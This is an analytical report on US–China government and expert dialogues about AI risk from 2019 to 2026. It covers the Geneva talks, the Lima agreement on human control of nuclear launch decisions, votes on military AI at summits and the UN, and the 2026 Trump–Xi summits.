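The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security is less well known and closer to government. It began in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The participants are scholars, former officials and retired officers. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua is a leading figure on the Chinese side. The Americans include Ryan Hass, who worked on China in Barack Obama's White House, and David Edelman,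 a former White House technology official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Both delegations rank cyberattacks and the misuse of biology among their main concerns. Xiao fears that AI will lower the barriers to sophisticated hacking and to the misuse of biology by small groups. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Edelman likewise said that both countries clearly worried about malicious use by people outside any government. Xiao also fears that if one country's AI system fails in a crisis, the other government may mistake the failure for an attack.

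Her colleague Sun Chenghao says neither country can handle some risks alone, including loss of control over advanced systems, terrorism, deepfakes and the difficulty of understanding how large models work. He would start official cooperation with these risks and leave most military questions for later, though he thinks the two countries could extend their 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons.

The participants do not claim to speak for anyone. Edelman said that the two governments do not trust each other on these issues, so the dialogue relies on mutual interest. He sees its unofficial status as an advantage because governments can deny any connection with an idea that fails and adopt one that works. Hass said that some rounds seem to achieve nothing and are then followed by sudden progress. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the dialogue contributes much to that progress or whether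 it merely follows an improvement in relations between the two governments.

### The consensus of October 2025

The experts who discussed *anquan* met in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025, for the eighth round of a dialogue on the digital economy. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a New York non-profit, convened it with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, led the eight Americans. Xu Lin, the fund's chairman, led a Chinese delegation of 16, mostly academics and people from industry associations. Chips, tariffs and mobile networks took up much of the agenda.

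On AI, they recommended that the two governments:

- start talks on AI safety and security, with a focus on evaluation methods that work in both countries;
- promote red lines for AI together at the UN and elsewhere, and bring in countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore;
- agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure;
- set up a high-level dialogue on loss of control between leading laboratories and safety experts, shielded from political pressure.

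The first proposal is the most practical. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations group thought compatible evaluations were more realistic in the near future than uniform standards. Each country could keep its own rules, including China's on political content, and a scientist in Washington could still interpret the results of a biological-risk test run in Shanghai. The third proposal would be much harder to achieve, because intelligence services regard foreign data centres as obvious targets and neither country could easily prove that it had stopped targeting them.

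The participants' agreement is not a fair sample of opinion in either capital, because people who spend four days at such a meeting already believe in talking. The group of people involved in these talks is also small. Xiao was in the Chinese delegation both here and in the dialogue with Brookings, and Paul Triolo, the consultant who later expected the governments to start with definitions, was one of the eight Americans. The participants wrote that unofficial talks were often the only place left for serious exchange, and asked both governments to build on them in 2026. The two presidents agreed on an official AI dialogue the following May, though nothing on the public record connects that decision to the recommendation.

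Neither list of delegates includes anyone from a company that builds frontier models, though the proposed talks on loss of control would need people from those companies most.

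## What happened at the 2024 Geneva talks?

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss their concerns about AI on 14 May 2024 in Geneva. They did not issue a joint text or agree on a second round. In August China announced that another round would take place "at an appropriate time", but the two sides did not hold one until September 2026, when the US had a different president.

### From Woodside to Geneva

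Biden and Xi agreed to the talks on 15 November 2023 at Woodside, a town south of San Francisco. Camp and Bachman quote the American readout, in which the two presidents affirmed the need to improve AI safety "through US-China government talks". The commitment was brief and set no date or agenda. At the same meeting, which Chinese officials call the San Francisco summit, the presidents also dealt with military communications and the trade in illegal drugs.

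The first round took six months to arrange, and the two governments had different ideas of its purpose. According to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024), a senior American official told reporters that the talks were "scoped to be focused on risk and safety", with an emphasis on advanced systems. The United States wanted to exchange views on technical risks and had no particular result in mind. CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* quoted an official who ruled out joint work on frontier research and said that American policies to protect technology were "not up for negotiation". The official also complained that China's rapid adoption of AI, including in its armed forces, often undermined the security of the United States and its allies, and saw the talks as a chance to tell Beijing so directly.

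China's Foreign Ministry announced a wider agenda the day before the meeting. The two sides would discuss the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The ministry said both governments had agreed to this. If so, the Americans had accepted an agenda that let China raise almost anything, including export controls.

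Camp and Bachman note that some American officials had publicly urged China and Russia to promise that only humans would control nuclear weapons, and thought the Geneva talks might soon produce agreement on this. Before the meeting, however, the official quoted by CNBC Africa would not say whether this issue would take priority.

### Seven hours in a hotel

The Japan Times (2024) reported that the meeting lasted seven hours, with roughly nine officials on each side. Both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a computer triggering a nuclear war.

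Two officials led the American delegation: Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security on the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao led the Chinese side. He ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, where AI was one part of his work on relations with the United States.

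The Chinese representatives asked Washington to reverse its tightening limits on the transfer of advanced technology, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). They also suggested joint AI research and development projects. The Americans had ruled out both ideas before arriving.

### The two readouts compared

Each government published its own account. The table compares the White House statement with the Chinese Foreign Ministry's WeChat post. The post is quoted from an unofficial English translation by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. "Absent" marks a point that one government left out.

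| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of the meeting | AI risk and safety | AI risks, global governance and "other issues of mutual concern" |
| Link to the 2023 summit | The presidents had wanted experts to address the risks of advanced AI | Both sides reaffirmed that they would carry out the presidents' consensus |
| Shared conclusion | Absent | Both recognised that AI brings opportunities and risks |
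| What AI should be | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "Beneficial, safe, and fair" |
| Developing countries | They should benefit from AI too | Absent |
| Global governance | Continue to build consensus | A common framework and standards, with the UN in a leading role |
| Misuse of AI | Concern about misuse, "including by the PRC" | Absent |
| American restrictions | Absent | A "stern stance" against restrictions and pressure |
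| Contact between the two governments | Keep lines of communication open on AI risk | Willing to communicate more with other countries, "including the United States", on global governance |
| Nuclear or other military uses | Absent | Absent |
| A second round | Absent | Absent |

The accounts agree on the date, the main participants, the link to the 2023 summit and the fact that both sides explained how they handle AI risks. Only China reported a conclusion shared by both delegations, and it was very weak. Both governments had already agreed to much more in the Bletchley Declaration.

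The American statement did not mention China's complaint about export controls, and the Chinese statement left out Washington's accusation that Beijing had misused AI. Adrienne Watson, the National Security Council's spokesperson, did not say what kind of misuse she meant, according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. Only the Americans mentioned developing countries, which is odd because China usually makes their needs a central part of its case.

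Neither government reported any discussion of military AI, though the subject probably came up, since the Japan Times reported a shared fear of nuclear war. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the meeting focused on military applications, but the agenda each government announced was much broader.

### The second round that never came

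Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, said the real test of the talks would be whether they continued. The education company DeepLearning.AI reported her remark in *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement*.

For a few months it looked as if the talks might continue. According to China-US Focus, Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said on 6 June that Washington wanted to keep talking. The two governments could, for example, tell each other how they were aligning frontier systems with human values.

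National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan then met Wang Yi near Beijing on 27 and 28 August. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), the two sides agreed on a second round of government talks on AI "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's meeting* (2024) lists AI safety and risk among the subjects they discussed but does not mention a second round. The next day, however, Sullivan told reporters in Beijing that he and his hosts had discussed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks", according to the White House's *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference* (2024). Both governments were therefore planning to continue, but neither gave a date.

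The presidents met again in Lima on 16 November, eleven days after Trump won the election, and made their statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan told reporters that the two countries were now building a foundation for work on AI safety. When a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement, Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not" (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, 2024).

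### Why the talks stalled

None of the three people who led the delegations seems to have published an account of the meeting. The explanations come mostly from analysts who did not attend, and from Sullivan, who oversaw American policy towards China at the time but does not say he went to Geneva.

The most common explanation is that the two sides sent mismatched delegations. Singer writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted to get export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander also call the meeting a mismatch, and say this caused it to drift into politics and trade.

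Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* contradicts this account of the American team. According to its analysis, technical expertise was "sorely lacking in Geneva", and both governments relied on generalist diplomats and security staff who had neither the skill to assess frontier models nor authority over them. The two accounts may differ because they use different standards of expertise. Chhabra and Center both worked mainly on emerging technology, as the legal scholar Karman Lucero pointed out in Project Syndicate. They were specialists compared with Yang, but in technology policy, which requires different skills from testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

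The Chinese team included officials from technical ministries and the internet regulator, so describing it as a group of foreign policy experts is also partly inaccurate. These bodies employ people who understand AI, though neither government named the officials it sent. China put a diplomat responsible for relations with America in charge. Geopolitechs concluded that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of those relations, much as it had treated talks on climate change, and that AI safety came second.

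The staffing seems to have followed from a difference in aims. American officials wanted to discuss only a short list of technical dangers. Chinese officials saw AI as one subject in a relationship where American restrictions were a major grievance, and they chose their delegation accordingly. More engineers on the Chinese side would have improved the discussion of risks, but they would have had no power to drop the grievance. The Americans also went beyond technical matters, using the meeting to complain about China's conduct.

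Export controls were the clearest point of conflict. Singer describes a possible "chips for safety" bargain, in which Washington would ease its controls on advanced chips and Beijing would promise stronger safety measures. The proposal made no progress in 2024, and he thinks Washington should reject it again. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, argued shortly after the meeting that nobody could fully separate talks on AI from the general state of US–China relations.

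But the controls do not explain why the dialogue ended. While they were in force, China agreed at Woodside to hold the talks, went to Geneva and supported a second round in August. In Lima, Xi objected to the controls again in his opening remarks but still agreed to the nuclear statement that day. The dispute limited what officials could achieve together, but Beijing did not make settling it a condition for meeting.

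The American election better explains why the talks ended. In August Sullivan said that he had not specifically discussed the vote with Xi, Wang or the general he met, though Chinese officials recognised that elections and transitions were sensitive periods. He declined to say what they had asked him about Kamala Harris, by then the Democratic candidate. No participant has said that Beijing delayed a second round to see who would win, but waiting would have been sensible, because any understanding with Biden's staff might have lasted only until January. Time was also short, since the first round had taken six months to arrange and at that pace a second would have fallen in mid-November, after the vote.

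Asia Society accepts that the channel did not survive the change of government, but mainly blames how the two sides had set it up, with no institution that had both the expertise and the authority to keep it going. This is a fair criticism, since a working group of agencies that test models would have been harder to let lapse than a meeting between two White House and State Department officials and a Chinese diplomat. But such a group probably would not have been enough on its own, because a new president could still have ended it. A president who wanted to continue the Geneva talks could also have appointed new people to lead them.

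### From 2024 to 2026

The Trump administration had other priorities in its first year. Camp and Bachman describe an early focus on competition, encouraged by the success of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and by Stargate, a large American investment in data centres. A new round of talks on AI risk would also have fitted badly with Vance's speech in Paris. Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the official dialogue did not resume.

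Trade relations were also poor for part of that time. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), the former adviser Sullivan pointed to the "extreme" export controls that China had placed on rare earths in the autumn of 2025. He thought rivalry made talks more necessary.

Experts kept meeting unofficially. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that one group was in Thailand at about the time of the Geneva talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, said before leaving for Thailand that people at such meetings can speak more candidly than officials may be able to. The Brookings dialogue with Tsinghua also continued through periods of high tension.

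MacCarthy and Schonander date the change to 7 April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release the model to the public. After that, both governments found it much harder to put off dealing with the danger of AI-assisted hacking. Five weeks later Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

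### What the meeting achieved

Singer writes that the Geneva talks failed to deliver meaningful progress. Sullivan concedes that they produced no significant results, but he calls holding them an important step and says the two sides identified "critical areas of risk that required further work". Neither government has published a list of those areas. Identifying them was a small achievement unless officials in both capitals kept a list and used it in 2026.

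Former Biden officials differ more over what such talks should achieve. Sullivan wants sustained, senior dialogue and would accept a modest start. He thinks nuclear arms control is only a partial guide, because inspectors can count warheads but can't easily tell what an algorithm can do. Chris McGuire, another former official, is more ambitious. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as wanting agreements that would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI" and modest ones on American capabilities. Sullivan and McGuire differ less over chip controls. Sullivan defended them in office, and McGuire would tighten them and keep them out of any safety talks. MacCarthy and Schonander think even McGuire's safety agreements are too ambitious for a first dialogue. They would have officials exchange testing methods without bargaining. By their standard, a meeting can succeed without an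 agreement, but Geneva fell short because it did not lead to regular exchanges.

The meeting also put about 18 officials in touch with one another. These contacts may have helped in the following months, but the American contacts became much less useful in January 2025, when Biden's appointees left office and the State Department's technology envoy lost his post.

The strongest argument for the Geneva talks is that they helped to produce the nuclear statement. Sullivan says the statement took more than a year to negotiate, so work on it began before Geneva, probably around the time of Woodside. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he said in Lima. "We had this agreement today." He did not credit Geneva with the change, and he and Wang could have settled the wording at their own regular meetings. Geneva was at most one stage in the negotiation, though it was the only one at which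 officials from both countries spent a whole day on AI.

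## What have they agreed about AI in nuclear and other military decisions?

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most specific understanding on military AI in both governments' accounts of their bilateral talks. The agreement is narrow, because computers could do most of the work leading up to a launch without violating it. Neither government has since joined the main international texts on the subject. The only public source for a broader understanding, from Shenzhen in November 2026, is what Treasury Secretary Bessent said on television.

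### The sentence from Lima

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's main readout has the same words, except for "stressed" in place of "affirmed". The sentence doesn't mention AI, and its only connection to AI is that both governments put it in their paragraph on the subject.

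The American readout adds that the two leaders stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024), which prints the two texts together, shows that China's main readout omits this, as well as the need to address the risks of AI systems and make them safer. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson included these points the next day in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), listing them among the meeting's "common understandings". Both governments are therefore on record with both sentences, though China put the one on military AI in a less prominent document.

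The wording of that sentence came from China, which in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative had asked major countries for a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. The sentence on nuclear weapons was closer to what American officials had been asking for. Each side seems to have accepted a phrase from the other, though neither has described it as an exchange.

### Why it took more than a year

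Agreement was not easy, even though hardly anyone argues for letting a computer start a nuclear war. Sullivan writes that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. By agreeing to it with the United States, China would show that it differed from Russia on a nuclear question.

In July 2024 Beijing suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Sullivan has an interest in presenting the statement as a hard-won success, but the suspension supports his claim that any nuclear issue was hard to discuss with China that year.

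The United States had made a broader promise on its own two years earlier. Biden's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 said that a human would stay "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. That year, Britain, France and the United States made a similar commitment in a paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. American officials then urged China and Russia to do the same.

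China didn't accept that formula at Lima. The American policy covers the actions that inform a decision and those that carry it out, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter in Lima asked whether China's position had changed, since two months earlier it had refused to endorse a text on military AI in Seoul that dealt with nuclear weapons. Sullivan would not speak for Beijing. But the Seoul text used the broader formula, so China could have accepted the Lima sentence without changing its position.

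### A false alarm, step by step

Suppose an American early-warning satellite detects sunlight reflecting off high cloud in several places over northern China, and the software classifies the reflections as missiles. Soviet software made the same mistake on 26 September 1983, when it reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, could not prove the warning was false, but he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, and he reported a malfunction.

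A missile from China would reach the United States in roughly half an hour, so everyone has to work quickly. A command centre compares the satellite's report with radar data and estimates how many missiles are coming and where they will land. Senior officers decide whether to call the president. If they do, they describe the attack and present possible responses with targets that planners have already chosen. The president picks one, or none. If he orders a launch, officers encode and send the order, and the crews check that it is genuine before they fire.

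AI could take part at every step. The table shows which steps would require a human under the Lima sentence and under the 2022 American policy.

| Step | What AI might do | Lima sentence (2024) | US policy (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite reports a launch | Decide whether the heat comes from a missile | Leaves open | Human in the loop |
| A command centre assesses the attack | Combine sensor data; estimate size and destination | Leaves open | Human in the loop |
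| Advisers present options | Rank the responses and predict their results | Leaves open | Human in the loop |
| Planners choose targets | Match weapons to targets | Leaves open | Human in the loop where critical to the decision |
| The president decides | Order a launch | Requires human control | Human in the loop |
| Crews carry out the order | Send, check and execute it | Unclear | Human in the loop |

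It is unclear how the promise applies to the last step. A machine that fired without an order would clearly break it, but one that carried out a president's order might not.

A president who launched because of this false alarm would have kept the Lima promise as long as he made the decision himself, even if he had only ten minutes, a screen showing an attack with 99 per cent confidence and a list of responses ranked by an AI model. Neither government has said how much time, or what independent information, a leader needs for the decision to count as under human control. The Lima sentence also does not cover the warning stage, where Petrov worked, so a country could replace officers like him with software and still comply.

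Nuclear-armed states' command systems already use techniques that count as AI, according to *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of the Security Council's five permanent members, all nuclear powers. The study describes newer deep learning models as a greater concern, because states may adopt them before anyone has verified that they are reliable, for fear of falling behind a rival.

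Keeping AI out of these steps would have drawbacks too. NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, says the likely uses include faster early warning, better assessment of an attack, and constant checks on the health of the command system in a crisis. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, argues that machine learning could reduce human error and bias when the danger is greatest. He also warns that its flaws could raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning". A good model might have recognised the sunlight in 1983, but one that gave too little weight to a radar that detects nothing might make a false alarm look more convincing.

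China's launch procedures are less public. The Pentagon has reported for several years that China is building the means to launch on warning, before incoming missiles land. If so, a false alarm will become as dangerous in Beijing as in Washington. CBS News reported that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. A telephone call could at least help an officer check a doubtful warning.

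### The military AI summits

Governments have also discussed military AI at three summits separate from the series that began at Bletchley. The Netherlands held the first in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. The United States and China were among the roughly 60 countries that endorsed its "call to action", a short text supporting responsible use of military AI and human accountability for what military systems do. It had no legal force and did not restrict any weapon. The organisers did not invite Russia.

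The American government used the same summit to launch its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. This is more practical than the call to action. Governments that join it promise, among other things, to:

- review the legality of military AI systems;
- have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses;
- train the people who operate the systems;
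- test the systems throughout their working lives;
- be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The first version also included the broader form of the American promise on nuclear weapons. The State Department removed that promise before it opened the text to other countries in November 2023. More than 50 countries joined over the following year, but China and Russia did not.

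The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a "blueprint for action" that restored the nuclear promise. About 60 countries endorsed the blueprint, including the United States, but China attended and declined to endorse it.

The third summit was held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the closing text, and that this time the United States, like China, did not. The text was still voluntary and set out 20 principles, such as human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, and testing. Two weeks later both governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which was less demanding and was not about weapons.

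Both countries have endorsed only the first and vaguest text from these summits. They may have had different reasons for not endorsing later ones. China held back while the United States was promoting them, and the United States stopped endorsing them after an administration that distrusts international rules took office.

### Votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the systems that command nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN library's record of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Mexico had proposed the resolution in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament and votes on drafts before the full Assembly does. The committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, also with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical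 Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*.

The United States voted against the resolution, as did Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, as well as Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). China abstained, as did India and Pakistan. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* points out that every state with nuclear weapons opposed the resolution or abstained.

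The resolution demands that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons. This is much broader than the Lima commitment because it would apply to the sensors, data links and planning tools involved in the false alarm as well as to the president's decision.

China's abstention is therefore compatible with what Xi had accepted a year earlier. India also abstained on the resolution, but in October 2026 its representative told a UN disarmament debate that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Nuclear-armed states seem willing to promise that a person will decide, but not to accept a demand from other countries about the systems behind the decision.

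The American vote is harder to reconcile with earlier policy, because in 2022 the United States, Britain and France had promised human involvement in much the same range of actions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's fear that a companion resolution on military AI could be a first step towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The association considers the vote on nuclear command consistent with that outlook. On this account, the United States objected mainly to the UN's role and much less to human control.

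The companion resolution was very mild, convening informal exchanges in Geneva where governments could discuss a report by the Secretary-General. Only North Korea and Russia had opposed a text on military AI in the committee's vote a year earlier, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. In 2025 the United States joined them in opposing the new resolution.

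American policy moved the same way on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Five countries opposed a resolution on these weapons in a United Nations committee in 2023, and the United States was not one of them, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The United States opposed a later resolution in 2025. China abstained both times.

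| Text | Date | United States | China | Vote or support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action | February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | About 60 countries |
| Autonomous weapons (UN committee) | November 2023 | Did not oppose or abstain | Abstained | 164–5–8 |
| US Political Declaration | November 2023 | Sponsor | Did not join | More than 50 countries by late 2024 |
| Seoul blueprint | September 2024 | Endorsed | Declined | About 60 countries |
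| Military AI (UN committee) | November 2024 | Did not oppose or abstain | Did not oppose or abstain | 165–2–6 |
| AI in nuclear command (General Assembly) | December 2025 | Against | Abstained | 118–9–44 |
| Military AI (General Assembly) | December 2025 | Against | Did not oppose or abstain | 167–5–5 |
| Autonomous weapons (General Assembly) | December 2025 | Against | Abstained | 164–6–7 |
| A Coruña text | February 2026 | Declined | Declined | 35 countries |

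China presumably supported the resolutions on military AI, since it was not among the countries that voted against them or abstained.

Large majorities at the UN have had little influence on the countries that own the weapons. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, calls the nuclear resolution a cautious move towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. The Assembly did, however, put AI in nuclear command on the provisional agenda of the session that began in September 2026, according to the operative text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

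### What happened at Shenzhen?

Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit goes well beyond Lima, because it covers conventional forces too. He described the understanding in three ways in his CNBC interview of 20 November 2026, according to the Reuters report that The Straits Times carried:

- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
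- no "major military operation" should begin "without a human being involved".

These are different promises. The first, read literally, would cover weapons the United States already has, such as a ship's defensive gun that fires at an incoming missile faster than any sailor could react. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every shot. Trump is unlikely to have given up the use of such weapons in one afternoon.

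The second version would leave small engagements to machines, but Bessent did not say what counts as "major". The third is the weakest, because a general could comply by ordering an offensive and then let software choose every target for a month. In armed forces, people already decide when to start an operation, since no country is known to let a computer begin a war.

VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks, and China's account of the meeting doesn't confirm it. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*, which quotes the Chinese readout at some length, reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that, according to the same readout,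 both sides promised more cooperation on AI. Neither article reports any link in the readout between human control and military decisions.

Xi had also used his phrase before Shenzhen. At the White House on 24 September, he spoke of keeping AI development "always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). The phrase goes back to China's 2023 Initiative. Xi uses it for AI in general, so repeating it in Shenzhen is no evidence of a new military understanding.

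Trump's own remarks do little to clarify what the two countries have agreed. He said that he and Xi had talked about AI and that both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report that Bloomberg cited in Mint. "Regulations" could mean many things, and at the APEC meeting the same day he rejected anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

Bessent probably did not invent the exchange. He travelled with Trump and sat beside him when the meeting opened, and China has not publicly contradicted him. Most likely, the two presidents agreed in conversation that humans should stay in charge of war, and Bessent made this sound more like a rule. Until one of the governments publishes a text, neither can hold the other to any of his three versions.

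The presidents did put their names to a written text with Vladimir Putin that day. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders committed to reforming the UN, planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum, objected to what they saw as abuses of jurisdiction by the International Criminal Court, and reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". None of the four points mentions AI.

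The Lima sentence, which the United States and China had both already accepted, would have fit naturally under the fourth point, but it is missing. Russia's earlier opposition to such language may explain why, though none of the three governments has said so. The three countries also promised, under that point, a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Officials could use the dialogue to discuss AI in warning systems, though the declaration does not call for this.

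### Is the promise worth anything?

Sceptics can object that these promises require no sacrifice, and that the Lima sentence changed nothing if both countries would have kept humans in control anyway. Sullivan himself told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Leaders also have a selfish reason to keep the decision, since neither an American president nor the head of the Chinese Communist Party wants a computer, or whoever programmed it, to have the power to start a nuclear war.

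Also, neither side can check that the other complies. Algorithms are harder to inspect than missiles, as Sullivan concedes, and nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. An American inspector would need to see the software for carrying out China's launch orders, and no Chinese government would allow that.

The claim that nobody would automate a launch is somewhat overstated, however. In the early 1980s, Soviet engineers considered a fully automatic system that would retaliate if a first strike killed the leadership. They settled on a semi-automatic one, Perimeter, which left the final decision to a small crew in a bunker. A country that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war might consider full automation again, especially as missiles become faster. It would then have to break a public promise, which its own generals and scientists could cite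 against the plan.

The Lima sentence also put China at odds with Russia, which was at least a small embarrassment. On this reading, it suggests that China did not see the subject as pure propaganda, since it would then have had no reason to annoy its partner over it. But the argument rests largely on Sullivan's account of the negotiations, and it is better evidence about China's diplomacy than about its command system.

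Defenders of such statements also expect them to lead to technical talks. Once two governments have accepted a principle, their experts can ask each other how they apply it without first arguing about whether it matters. In a project that the State Department's arms control bureau supported, the European Leadership Network, a London think tank, recommended that officials discuss keeping human control over nuclear systems while experts in unofficial talks work out practical ways to ensure human oversight.

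This has not happened between the two governments in the two years since Lima, at least in public. On the day of the statement, Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024) reported in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* that it was unclear whether further talks would follow. The official AI dialogue lapsed two months later, and neither side has announced any discussion of nuclear warning systems since it resumed. The sceptics are right about the results so far, but their doubts about the principle are less well supported, because no nuclear-armed state has openly rejected it, even those that voted against the UN's version.

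The strongest legal constraint on the American side comes from domestic law. In December 2024, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. This policy covers launch crews, which the Lima sentence may not do. A later Congress could change the policy, but a president would find it harder to drop than a sentence in a readout.

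Useful technical talks could begin without inspections. The Atlantic Council's Kitsch Liao told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price". American and Chinese officers could work through a false alarm like the one above without revealing any code. They could then agree, for instance, that a warning based on one AI system's judgement should never reach a leader until a different kind of sensor has confirmed it. Neither side could verify the other's compliance, but both would have good reason to comply, since a false alarm would endanger the country that made the mistake as well as its enemy.

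Bessent and He Lifeng, who now lead the AI talks, are poorly placed to organise this because neither runs a warning centre or commands a missile force.

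## What did the Trump–Xi summits of 2026 agree on AI?

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. After the Washington summit, both governments announced, in almost the same words, a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. No other AI commitment from the three meetings appears in official texts from both sides. Only Bessent mentioned a plan to compare ways of testing models, and only Trump mentioned joint safety mechanisms.

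### Beijing, May

Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China's Foreign Ministry then said the presidents had held a "constructive exchange" on AI and announced an agreement to set up a dialogue between their governments, according to the newsletter aisafetychina in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

The White House's fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It covers Iran, North Korea, two new economic boards, an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm sales, and poultry.

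The omission is odd, because Bessent counted the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three "most important achievements". The fact sheet centres on the other two, which concern trade and investment. Perhaps its drafters wanted to list gains for American workers, farmers and industry, as its full title suggests, and talks about risk offered none. Until September, the public record of the agreement consisted of China's announcement and remarks by American officials.

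Bessent described the talks as "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. He thought they could start within four to eight weeks. China did not confirm that timetable, and the two sides took about 18 weeks to start.

Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had hinted at a wider agenda. He wanted the two countries to "race to the top" on safety and to "check brakes before setting off". The two governments' concerns overlapped most on crime and terrorism. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI.

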